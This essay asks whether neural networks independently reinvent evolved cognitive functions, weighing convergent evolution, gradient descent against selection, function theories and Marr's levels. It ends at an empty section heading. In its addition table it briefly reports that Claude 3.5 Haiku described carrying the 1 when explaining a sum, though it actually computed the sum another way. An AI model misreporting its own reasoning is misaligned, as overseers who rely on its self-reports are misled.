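# Do Neural Networks Reinvent Evolved Cognitive Functions? Convergence, Design and Anthropomorphism

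## The claim and its five premises

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns an ability from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers who look inside trained networks often find parts that resemble something neuroscientists had already described in animals, such as edge detectors or an internal map of space. Some conclude that the network has reinvented a function that evolved in brains. The resemblance could also have other causes, and much of the dispute over such findings is about what caused it.

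A public example is Christopher Olah's address at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Olah is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. He said that his team keeps finding "structures that mirror results from human neuroscience" (Olah, *Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026). He also spoke of evidence of introspection, and of internal states that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief, but said he did not know what this meant.

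Pope Leo XIV is more skeptical in the encyclical that Olah had come to help present. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and "do not feel joy or pain". The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* quotes this passage alongside Olah's remarks.

The two statements differ less than they seem to. A system that imitates a function might have only its outward appearance, might have acquired the function itself by copying people, or might have the function without any accompanying experience. Olah's word "mirror" allows the same possibilities. To choose among them, we need to know how anything forms inside a network.

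### What training does to a network

A network consists of simple units, which engineers call neurons because the idea came from brains. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not. A modern unit does slightly more. It takes in several numbers x, multiplies each by a weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero:

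output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights determine what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit receives a small patch of an image, with weights of +1 on the pixels in the left half, −1 on those in the right half, and b at zero. On a uniformly grey patch, the two halves cancel and the output is zero. On a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, the output is high. The unit therefore detects one kind of vertical edge, although it contains only a list of numbers. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer receives the previous layer's outputs, so later layers can combine edges into shapes and shapes into faces.

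Nobody has to choose those weights. They start out random, and the designers specify an objective, a formula that turns the network's errors on the training examples into a single number, the loss L. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed a little, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

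w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope and η sets the size of the step. After many steps the network performs the task, and if detecting edges helps, some units may have become edge detectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same example and describes such "features" as patterns learned from the data rather than coded by hand. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) explains that a trained model encodes whatever features improve its performance, whether or not a human can interpret them. So a given unit need not do one nameable thing, and a researcher who looks for an edge detector or a state of fear is the one supplying that label.

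A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a network that works on text. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that software cuts the text into chunks called tokens and converts them to numbers, the numbers pass through the layers, and the final layer produces a new token, after which the process repeats. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. In post-training, developers refine the network with further selected examples and with rewards for answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. Both stages matter for any comparison with human minds, because pretraining rewards a network for reproducing what people wrote, and raters may well prefer answers that sound like a considerate person.

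When researchers say that a feature "emerged", they often mean only that no one specified it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines emergence in this sense, as behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic uses the word the same way for a structure in Claude that the company did not design and that resembles what a theory of conscious access describes. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also records a second use, in which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

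*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example of the size-related sense. A model with 6 billion adjustable numbers got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some jumps like this look gradual when researchers score the answers more finely. Whether the change is gradual or sudden matters little for the comparison with brains, because any process can produce a function slowly or suddenly.

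Krakauer and colleagues also make a more useful distinction, between "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, order arises from simple parts that follow simple rules, as in a crystal. In knowledge-in emergence, order comes from structured information that a system extracts from a complex environment, as in brains, economies and language models. A feature that nobody designed may therefore have come from the environment, which for a language model is largely human writing.

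### The convergence argument

Convergence here means that two systems reach the same function by separate routes because they face similar problems that the function helps solve. For a network and some function F, the argument is as follows.

1. Animals have F because it solved a problem for them.
2. The network has F too.
3. The demands of a similar problem explain why the network has it.
4. The designers did not put F in.
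5. The network did not learn F from the products of minds that already have it.

Therefore, the network reinvented F independently.

The steps are easiest to follow in a case that involves no human text. Guangyu Robert Yang and his collaborators trained networks to classify odours. In flies and mice, each olfactory sensory neuron responds through one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type send their signals to a shared cluster called a glomerulus. The glomeruli then connect, sparsely and in no apparent order, to a larger layer of cells. The trained networks developed the same layout. In MIT's *Artificial networks learn to smell like the brain*, Yang says that the training algorithm "has no resemblance to the actual process of evolution", and the article infers that the brain's olfactory network is optimally suited to its task.

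Premise 5 looks safe in this case, because the networks learned from odours and their labels, and neither contains a description of a fly's brain. Premise 4 is more open to question, because researchers choose the number and sizes of the layers before training, and it is unclear how much of the layout those choices fixed.

The odour study also shows how the argument can be useful in neuroscience. *Brain-machine convergent evolution* argues that parallels between brains and artificial networks are informative because the systems are so different. If two systems have little in common besides the task, whatever else they share probably comes from the task. This inference depends on the systems being independent, which premises 4 and 5 ensure. A similarity that the designers built in, or that the network copied, is weak evidence about what the task requires.

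Olah had been moving towards this view for some years. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note he described as rough and speculative, he wrote that he used to think the link between artificial networks and neuroscience was superficial. He changed his mind because his team kept finding things that neuroscientists had already found. His latest example was a set of units in CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. One of these units responds to both pictures of Spider-Man and his written name, much as some neurons in the human brain respond to a particular person in both photographs and text. He also compared the way different networks repeatedly form the same features to convergent evolution, such as the separate appearance of echolocation in dolphins and bats.

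The convergence argument joins these two comparisons by counting the brain as one more independent run. This is a larger step than it seems, because two image networks often share training data and much of their design. Their agreement may reflect those shared conditions and be weak evidence about the problem that animals faced. The CLIP units may also not have arisen independently of the brain, since CLIP learned from captions written by people, who already have neurons of this kind.

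### Four ways the argument can fail

An invented example makes the alternatives easier to tell apart. A team trains a small network to steer a simulated fish, which gains points for eating and loses them all if a pike catches it. The team finds a unit that switches on when the pike comes into view and stays on for some seconds after the pike has gone. They call it wariness. Suppose that real fish also stay wary after a predator leaves their sight, because it is usually still close by.

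According to the convergence account, the simulated pike tends to circle back, so fish that left their hiding place at once got eaten during training. Gradient descent therefore strengthened whatever kept the fish hidden a little longer.

Someone who denies premise 2 thinks the network has no wariness to explain. The team might switch the unit off and find that the fish hides for just as long as before. The unit may instead track the dimmer light among the weeds. With several hundred units to search, the team was always likely to find one whose activity resembled what they had in mind. This is *projection*, where the likeness lies in the observers' description or method of measurement.

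Premise 3 may instead be false even though the unit is real and does keep the fish hidden. The simulated pike never comes back, so hiding longer doesn't benefit the fish. When the team retrains the network from different random weights, the new fish swim out immediately. Wariness was a by-product of one training run, and its match with real fish is a *coincidence*.

If premise 4 fails, what remains is *imposed structure*. The engineers had made every unit's activity fade slowly to keep training stable, so any response would outlast its cause. They might also have rewarded the network for time under cover, or trained fifty networks and published the one that behaved most like a fish. They could have done any of this without intending to build wariness or noticing that they had.

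Premise 5 would be false if the network had first learned to reproduce the recorded movements of live fish. It would hide for as long as they did because matching them lowered its loss, and it would have learned to do so even if no pike ever appeared in the simulation. In this case of *inheritance from data*, evolution produced the wariness once, in the fish, and the network learned it from the recordings.

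Each of these accounts can be partly true of the same network. A slow fade might make wariness easy to learn, and the returning pike might be why training kept it. A doubt about premise 1 concerns animals rather than the network, specifically whether they really owe their version of F to the problem in question.

In language models, premises 3 and 5 become hard to separate. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that a model recreates human-like cognitive structures because they are "the most efficient way to navigate the geometry of human language". That sounds like premise 3. But the model's task is to predict what people write, so any trait that affected the writing can be useful to it, whether or not the trait would help with anything else. Keeping track of a narrator's fear, for example, helps to predict the narrator's next sentence, so a fear-like state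 in the model could be both efficient and inherited. To make a case for convergence, one would have to show that the state also helps solve a problem that would exist without human writers.

Olah said at the Vatican that the models are "grown, on a structure modeled after the brain", and on "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech". The structure is a reason to examine premise 4 closely, and the inheritance is a reason to do the same for premise 5.

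### Consciousness and capability

The five premises concern what a function does and how a network came to have it, and none mentions experience. The odour networks could satisfy all five without anyone supposing that they smell anything. Public discussion tends to mix questions about function with questions about experience. The research paper on Claude's workspace uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, by the count in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). Yet Anthropic stops short of calling its models conscious, and states in its summary that the results do not settle whether Claude feels anything. The encyclical also discusses the two topics together, but a reader can accept Leo's denial that machines feel joy or pain and still think that some of them have reinvented an evolved function.

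A link does exist if one adds a theory on which having a certain function is enough for consciousness. Even then, the convergence argument would add little, because on such a theory it doesn't matter how the system came to have the function. A function that engineers built in, or that a model picked up from human writing, would count just as much as a reinvented one.

The claim that networks are as capable as people is also separate. Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for over a century, as Krakauer and colleagues point out. They do it with functions that engineers built in. Conversely, a network can have edge detectors like those in a cat's visual system and be useful only for sorting photographs.

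Capability and likeness may still go together in practice. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared the internal activity of 630 language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that performed better also corresponded more closely to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. The paper calls this a form of convergent evolution, and premise 3 would lead us to expect something like it. But the correlation is stronger among language models, which learned from human writing, and getting better at modeling that writing might well be enough to make a model more like the people who wrote it.

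## Convergent evolution, and whether training can be an instance of it

*Alignment between Brains and AI* applied the term "convergent evolution" to language and vision models. The term comes from biology, where it has a narrower meaning, and biologists have argued for decades about how to recognise a case and what to conclude from one.

A feature shared by two species is *homologous* if both inherited it from a common ancestor. A human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous, even though they do different jobs. Features are *analogous* if they serve a similar function but were not inherited from a common ancestor, and the process that produces them is convergent evolution. The same organs can be either, depending on how they are described. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but analogous as wings, because that ancestor could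 not fly.

*Parallelism* and *deep homology* are intermediate cases. In parallelism, two lineages separately evolve a feature by altering the same inherited genes or developmental processes. (Some biologists reserve the word for close relatives.) In deep homology, separately evolved structures depend on ancient, shared genes or cell types. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* gives the example of *Distal-less*, a homologous gene that helps build structures that are not homologous, such as the eyespots on butterfly wings, the limbs of four-legged animals and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives.

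### Separate eyes with shared genes

An octopus eye and a human eye both have a cornea, an iris, a lens and a retina, but their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*). The two also develop differently. The octopus eye forms from embryonic skin that folds inwards, whereas the human eye grows from the tissue that becomes the brain, and the growing eye causes the skin above it to form a lens.

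Genetic evidence complicates the claim that camera eyes evolved independently in vertebrates and cephalopods. A gene called *Pax6* helps to start eye development in animals as different as flies and people. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* notes that genes in this group can make a fly grow extra eyes in the wrong places. In 1999 Walter Gehring and Kazuho Ikeo argued from *Pax6* that both camera eyes descend from a single prototype.

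Ogura, Ikeo and Gojobori (2004), in *Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression for Convergent Evolution of Camera Eye*, found that 729 (69%) of the 1,052 genes that were active in the octopus eye and matched known proteins were also active in the human eye. They estimated that 1,019 of the 1,052 already existed in the common ancestor.

These numbers make the eyes look less independent than they are. The analysis left out another 1,772 octopus sequences that matched no known protein, and any genes peculiar to the octopus would be among them. An animal can also have most of the ancestral genes without having eyes, since 714 of the 1,019 occur in nematode worms, which are eyeless.

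The answer also varies between parts of the eye. Gavriouchkina and colleagues suggest, based on gene activity in individual squid cells, that the ancestor's eye may already have had two types of photoreceptor and two groups of neurons. The squid's lens, however, was not inherited from that ancestor, since it consists of proteins specific to the squid's own branch of the animal kingdom.

### Bird and mammal brains

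The same question arises for cognition, because crows and parrots match apes on many tasks even though their brains look quite different. The lineages of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago. In mammals, the region associated with reasoning is the neocortex, a sheet with six layers. Birds instead have clusters of neurons, the largest of which is the dorsal ventricular ridge.

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how two anatomists reached opposite conclusions about these structures. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in birds' brains, found circuits like those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had both inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the two structures had evolved separately, because they grow from different areas of the pallium, the upper part of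 the forebrain.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 brought new methods to the dispute. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, geckos and mice. In all three animals, sensory information passes from neurons that receive it from the thalamus to neurons that integrate it, and then to neurons that send the result out of the pallium. The team injected chick embryos at several ages with a chemical that dividing cells take up, which marked the neurons that formed at each age. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, whereas other cortical neurons form before them in the mouse. Geckos have one circuit that develops like the mammalian neocortex and another that develops like the bird's ridge.

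The team also compared gene activity in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, were very similar in chick and mouse. Excitatory neurons, which form the three stations, had mostly diverged. The exception was a group in the chick's mesopallium, a region outside the basic circuit, which resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) found much the same in chickens, mice and lizards, and also found that the excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region are conserved. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the DNA sequences that switch genes on in each cell type. These sequences also matched closely between birds and mammals for inhibitory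 neurons and less consistently for excitatory ones, and the mesopallium was again closest to the deep cortical layers.

The case for separate origins depends on an assumption that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state openly: a circuit inherited from a common ancestor should still develop in the same place and order. They support it by using the same marking technique on the cerebellum, which everyone agrees is inherited, and finding a tightly conserved sequence. But a structure can persist for a very long time while the way embryos build it changes. Resemblance between adult cells doesn't establish a common origin either, because Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons from two different regions of the chick's pallium become more alike in gene activity late in development.

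Specialists therefore interpret the results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, but Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better. The most defensible reading is probably that the circuit arose separately but from partly inherited cells. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a co-author of the three-species study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt because those wings are also new structures made from an old limb.

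### What separate origins are evidence for

Stephen Jay Gould, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), imagined rewinding the history of life and replaying it. He thought the outcome would be quite different each time, because small early accidents decide which lineages survive. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) with a long catalogue of convergences. He argued that there are few workable solutions and that something like human intelligence would probably evolve again.

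The philosopher Russell Powell argues in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that many of these examples don't count against Gould. Two lineages that share most of their developmental machinery may evolve the same feature because of that machinery, which could itself be one of Gould's accidents. Only repetition from sufficiently different starting points suggests that the problem itself favours the solution.

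Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose half the lineages facing a problem evolve some feature if the problem favours it, and a tenth evolve it if the problem doesn't. Finding one lineage with the feature multiplies the odds that the problem favours it by five (0.5 / 0.1). A second lineage that evolved it separately multiplies them by five again, for a total of 25. A second lineage that inherited it from the same ancestor adds nothing, and one that inherited half the ingredients adds something in between. A lineage that faced the problem without evolving the feature lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.5 / 0.9, but catalogues of convergence tend to leave such lineages out.

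The philosopher Adrian Currie is more optimistic about using convergence in particular cases. In *Convergence as Evidence* (2013), he argues that convergence is central to confirming claims about adaptation, although an inference from one lineage to another is weak until other kinds of evidence support it.

*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that birds and mammals separately evolved a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, large numbers of associative neurons in the pallium, a dense supply of dopamine to associative areas, and flexible mechanisms for working memory. The proposed conclusion is that complex cognition can hardly do without these four features. But birds and mammals are only two lineages, and both started with a pallium and a dopamine system. Octopuses solve puzzles and escape from tanks with brains structured very differently from ours. The four features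 may be hard to replace only in lineages that started with a vertebrate brain.

### By-products and premise 1

Premise 1 of the convergence argument, that animals have the function because it solved a problem for them, is a claim about why the function evolved, which is a separate question from whether it evolved more than once. In 1979 Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against accepting such claims too readily. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that are always created when a dome rests on rounded arches. Mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same mistake by inventing a purpose for every trait.

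Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, applies the warning to neural networks. She imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain how. Both devices warm up when connected to electricity, but the radiator is a poor model of the bulb, which produces its heat in the course of producing light. Similarly, people can play chess, but their brains did not evolve for it, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on chess to work as a player's brain does.

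Describing a function too narrowly causes a related difficulty. Telling zebras from tigers surely helped some of our ancestors. But a network trained only on that task could succeed by classing everything black and white as a zebra, which would be no use to an animal that also has to recognise many other things. Philosophers call this the grain problem. We can describe the pressures on an animal finely or coarsely, and the biology doesn't settle which description is right. This also affects premise 3, because whether a network and an animal faced "a similar problem" depends on how finely we describe the problem.

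Selection favours a cognitive function only when individuals differ in it, the difference is partly heritable, and those who have more of it leave more offspring because of what it does. Showing that a function is useful is therefore not enough to show that selection favoured it. Mountain chickadees, which hide seeds and retrieve them in winter, provide some of the better evidence of such selection. In 2019 Benjamin Sonnenberg, Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues reported tests in which each wild bird had to remember which of several feeders would open for it. Young birds that did better on these tests of spatial learning and memory were more likely to survive the winter.

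Few of the functions that researchers report in networks have evidence like this. The case is easy to make for basic vision, because so much behaviour depends on it, but much harder for introspection, which might be a by-product of language or of reasoning about other people. A by-product could still appear in both brains and networks if solving the same problem produces it in both. The argument would then have to be about that problem, and premise 1 would be false as stated.

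### Selection and gradient descent compared

If premise 1 holds for some function, the next step in the convergence argument is to compare what natural selection produced with what gradient descent produced. Engineers also choose among designs before and between training runs, so there are three processes to compare.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers' choice of designs |
|---|---|---|---|
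| What varies | Heritable traits across a population | The weights of one network, from step to step | Architectures, objectives and training data |
| What feedback is used | How many offspring each whole organism leaves | The slope of the loss for each weight | Test scores and the engineers' judgement |
| What is retained | Variants whose carriers reproduce more | The adjusted weights | Designs that people go on using |
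| What is inherited | Genes, from which each new brain has to develop | The weights themselves, at the next step | Code, published ideas and sometimes trained weights |

Natural selection and gradient descent have more in common mathematically than the table suggests. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande derived an equation for how the average traits of a population change in one generation:

Δz̄ = G · ∇ ln W̄

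Here z̄ is the list of average trait values, W̄ is the population's average fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ is the direction in which the logarithm of fitness rises most steeply. In Lande's equation, the population moves a small step up the slope of fitness, much as the weights in gradient descent move a small step down the slope of the loss. In both cases, the step depends only on the slope at the current point. The equation assumes, among other simplifications, that the fitness of a trait doesn't depend on how common it is.

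The main difference between the formulas is that evolution's has a matrix, G, where gradient descent's has the step size η. G describes how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits vary together. If a population has no heritable variation in some direction, selection cannot move it that way, however useful the change would be. If two traits vary together, selection for one also changes the other, which is one source of by-products. Gradient descent can adjust any weight that affects the loss, without needing existing variants. Networks also have by-products, since changing a weight to improve one ability may alter another that uses the same weight.

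The formulas leave out other differences. Animals have to eat, mate and resist disease while their brains evolve, and every ancestor had to survive long enough to reproduce, whereas a half-trained network can be useless without consequence. Brain tissue also uses energy, but training doesn't penalize a network's energy use unless its designers add a penalty to the loss. A function that evolved because it saved energy might therefore never appear in a network, even one that performs the same task perfectly.

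The engineers' column is the closest to biological evolution in one respect, because designs have lineages. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) collects 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or changed part of an AI system. When they removed a whole component, performance fell in 68% of cases and improved in 13%. Spiro argues that the overall distribution of effects resembles that of mutations in living things. He also counts 14 design features that different groups invented separately three to five times.

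The resemblance is weaker than it sounds. Spiro had to reconstruct the biological distributions from published summaries, and he concedes that any modular piece of engineering might show a similar pattern. It is also doubtful that the inventions were separate, since AI researchers read one another's papers. Unlike mutation, engineering may be informed by knowledge of the brain, so a function that engineers add to a network may break premise 4.

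### Evolution or learning within a lifetime

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein propose that brains and artificial networks, much like natural selection, "blindly fit the task-relevant structure of the world" when they adjust their parameters, a phrase Elber-Dorozko quotes. They draw this parallel even though gradient descent might seem more like an animal's learning than its species' evolution. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, whom Elber-Dorozko also quotes, compare the modeller's whole search with evolution, development and learning taken together.

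Anthony Zador's *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) stresses how little of an animal's behaviour comes from learning. Spiders hunt and foals stand soon after birth, with hardly any experience to learn from. Much of the necessary wiring must come from the genome, but the genome is far too small to list the connections. With 10¹¹ neurons and, conservatively, 1,000 connections for each, a list for the human brain would need about 37 bits to identify each target:

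10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times fewer. Zador infers that the genome contains compact rules for wiring a brain, and that whatever evolution had produced had to pass through this "genomic bottleneck" in every generation. A network that starts from random weights has no such inheritance, so it has to learn in training much of what an animal inherits. The network also keeps every weight it learns, with no bottleneck to favour compact solutions.

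This is a good reason not to equate training with an animal's learning. Whether it weakens the convergence argument depends on the function. If newborn animals have the function, as newborn foals have the ability to stand, then selection produced it, and training may have arrived at the same result by a different process. If animals learn it, premise 1 needs rewording. Reading is the clearest example. Literate people have brain areas that respond to written words, but writing is far too recent for those areas to have evolved for it. A network that formed letter detectors would resemble something people learn using visual abilities that evolved for other purposes.

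### Extending the term to machines

In *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, Erez Simony, Shany Grossman and Rafael Malach propose extending the concept of convergent evolution to artificial systems. Training a single network is not strictly evolution, since nothing reproduces. But gradient descent, like selection, adapts a system to a problem, so the extension seems reasonable as long as the two processes are separate.

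Their own demonstration concerns grid cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular triangular lattice. They show that these cells can be modeled as working like the building blocks of JPEG image compression. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, and discards the detail that viewers are least likely to miss. Grid cells might provide a similar set of patterns, from which the brain could assemble an approximate map of any space.

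The example is strong on independence, since the JPEG standard dates from 1992 and neuroscientists first described grid cells in 2005. It is weaker on function, because grid cells could serve as such a code without actually doing so. And because engineers designed JPEG, it is not evidence of what training produces.

Trained networks raise a more serious objection to the proposal, which relies on how different brains and machines are. Two things can be very different without being independent. A photograph differs from a face in almost every physical respect, yet it looks like the face because a camera copied it. Daniel Bear, then a researcher in Yamins' group, made a similar point about image networks and the visual system in Stanford University's *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain*. He said their correspondence was "not entirely a coincidence, because one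 directly inspired the other", though he still found it remarkably close.

Simony and colleagues could answer that the copying is only partial, just as eyes and bird brains are only partly inherited from a common ancestor. The designers of early vision networks took the idea of successive layers from studies of visual cortex, but the networks learned their weights in training. Similarities between those weights and the brain could therefore still have arisen independently, unless the copied layers allowed few other outcomes.

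## What it takes for a brain and a network to share a cognitive function

Even if a trained network independently came to resemble part of a brain, the two might not share a function, because circuits with similar wiring can do different jobs. Systems with nothing in common internally can also do the same job. Premise 2, that the network has F too, therefore depends on what it means to have a function. The two main philosophical accounts define a part's function either by its history or by what it does now.

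### Selected effects and causal roles

Naming a function often explains why something exists. In 1973, Larry Wright turned this idea into a definition, discussed in Godfrey-Smith's *Functions*: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea into the theory of *selected-effect function*, which defines a trait's function as the effect for which past selection favoured it.

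Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, illustrates the theory with zebras. According to the leading hypothesis, zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies, so striped animals left more offspring. Hearts make a noise as well as pumping blood, but the noise is a side effect because selection didn't favour hearts for it. The theory also allows for malfunction. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because its history hasn't changed. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, considers it important that a thing can have a function it can't perform.

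Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, leaves history out. He starts with something a whole system can do and explains it by what the parts can do. On his definition of *causal-role function*, a part x has the function of φ-ing in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if

- x is able to φ in s, and
- A adequately explains the capacity to ψ, in part by appealing to x's ability to φ.

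For the heart, s is the circulatory system, ψ is carrying food and oxygen around the body, and φ is pumping. Cummins points out that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, we would still explain their flight by what their wings do.

The definition allows functions that seem trivial. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, so one could explain the body's overall hum by the noises of its parts, and thumping would then be a function of the heart. Cummins replies that such analyses explain little. An analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the parts' organisation has to account for the difference. Explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros meets this standard much better than explaining a noise by smaller noises.

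Godfrey-Smith thinks both kinds of function are real and neither reduces to the other. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, objects that physiologists don't use Cummins' notion as he first defined it and also rely on an idea of normal functioning. This matters for comparisons with networks because researchers usually take a healthy brain as the standard, and selection history is one way to define "healthy".

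A network can share a causal-role function with a brain, because Cummins' definition doesn't require a system to have cells or ancestors. He thought it plausible that a person and a machine could solve a problem in substantially the same way, because the organisation of simple abilities mostly explains how they solve it. He didn't think a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds in substantially the same way, because the bell has no complicated organisation for the synthesiser to share.

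### Whether training can confer selected-effect functions

Sharing a selected-effect function is harder. The traditional theory requires a trait to have helped its bearers reproduce, and a network's weights don't reproduce. Garson considers this restriction arbitrary. Neurons don't reproduce either, but some outlast others because of what they do, and an infant may keep using one kind of cry because it brings a parent sooner. His generalised account therefore also counts an activity as a function if it caused a trait to be retained while other traits disappeared.

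*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues similarly that, in a language model, the function of a configuration of weights is whatever it did to lower the training loss. But being retained can't be enough to give something a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks resisting erosion is the function of their hardness. Garson now excludes the rocks by requiring a population of things of the same type that affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Rocks tumbling down a mountain are excluded too, because although they may smash one another, they don't use up anything the others need.

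It is debatable whether a network contains such a population. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes gradient descent in very large networks as variation and selection that produces non-random weight patterns. The common resource might be the remaining error. If two groups of weights could each fix the same mistake, the group that improves faster leaves less error, so the other receives smaller adjustments and may never develop. This looks like competition, but one weight can belong to several groups, which makes it hard to treat the groups as separate members of a population.

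Even if training gives a network functions, they may differ from an animal's. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes a language model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from functions that concern the world, and argues that a model can acquire the latter when human raters reward it for true statements. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that pretraining alone could supply them. Unlike a rabbit's fear, whose function is to keep the rabbit alive, a fear-like state in a model might therefore have the function of predicting a frightened narrator's words.

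For these reasons, premise 2 is best read as a claim about causal-role function. A selected-effect reading would add the claim that the network has F because of what F does, which is largely what premise 3 is supposed to establish.

### Marr's three levels

Two systems can be alike at one level of description and different at another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three such levels in *Vision* (1982). The *computational* level describes the problem a system solves, the *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level describes its physical machinery. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) explains that a computational-level theory should cover why the goal is appropriate and the logic of the strategy for reaching it, in addition to listing inputs and outputs.

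Marr's example was a supermarket till. Addition is the right thing for it to compute because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and the bill shouldn't depend on the order of the goods. Many systems can add, and they differ in how they do it. Here are four ways to work out 36 + 59:

| System | Problem | Steps towards 95 | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child adding in columns | Addition | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Brain, pencil and paper |
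| Child counting on | Addition | 60, 61, 62 and so on, for 36 steps | Brain and fingers |
| Binary calculator | Addition | 100100 + 111011 = 1011111, with one carry, from the 32s to the 64s | Transistors |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Addition | Estimates the rough size of the sum and separately works out that it ends in 5 | Network running on computer chips |

The last row comes from work Anthropic published in 2025. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1.

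All four systems are the same at the computational level. At the algorithmic level, the calculator is closer to the first child than the second child is, although the children have the same kind of brain. Systems with similar machinery or similar answers may therefore use different methods. In a debate about language models and linguistics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) similarly reports several critics' caution that a model matching people's behaviour may still process sentences quite differently.

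The caution also applies to theories of human thought. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that behaviour once thought to show that people think by manipulating symbols is weaker evidence for that view now that neural networks behave similarly. Symbols might still correctly describe the problem, even if networks or brains solve it by other means.

One response is to make only computational-level claims. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) compares human and machine learning at this level so that the comparison doesn't depend on implementation details. Such claims are easier to defend but often weaker than the claims researchers want to make. For example, a report that a network contains a map of space is a claim about its representations, which correct navigation alone wouldn't establish.

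Others think Marr's lowest level, implementation, combines things that should be separate. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) adds a level for computational architecture, the way processors and memory are organised. An artificial network belongs at that level because its units are not physical objects and the same network can run on different chips. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) divides implementation into a system's causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's links with its surroundings. A network might match a brain's causal structure in some respect without having a body to regulate.

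### Multiple realisation and its critics

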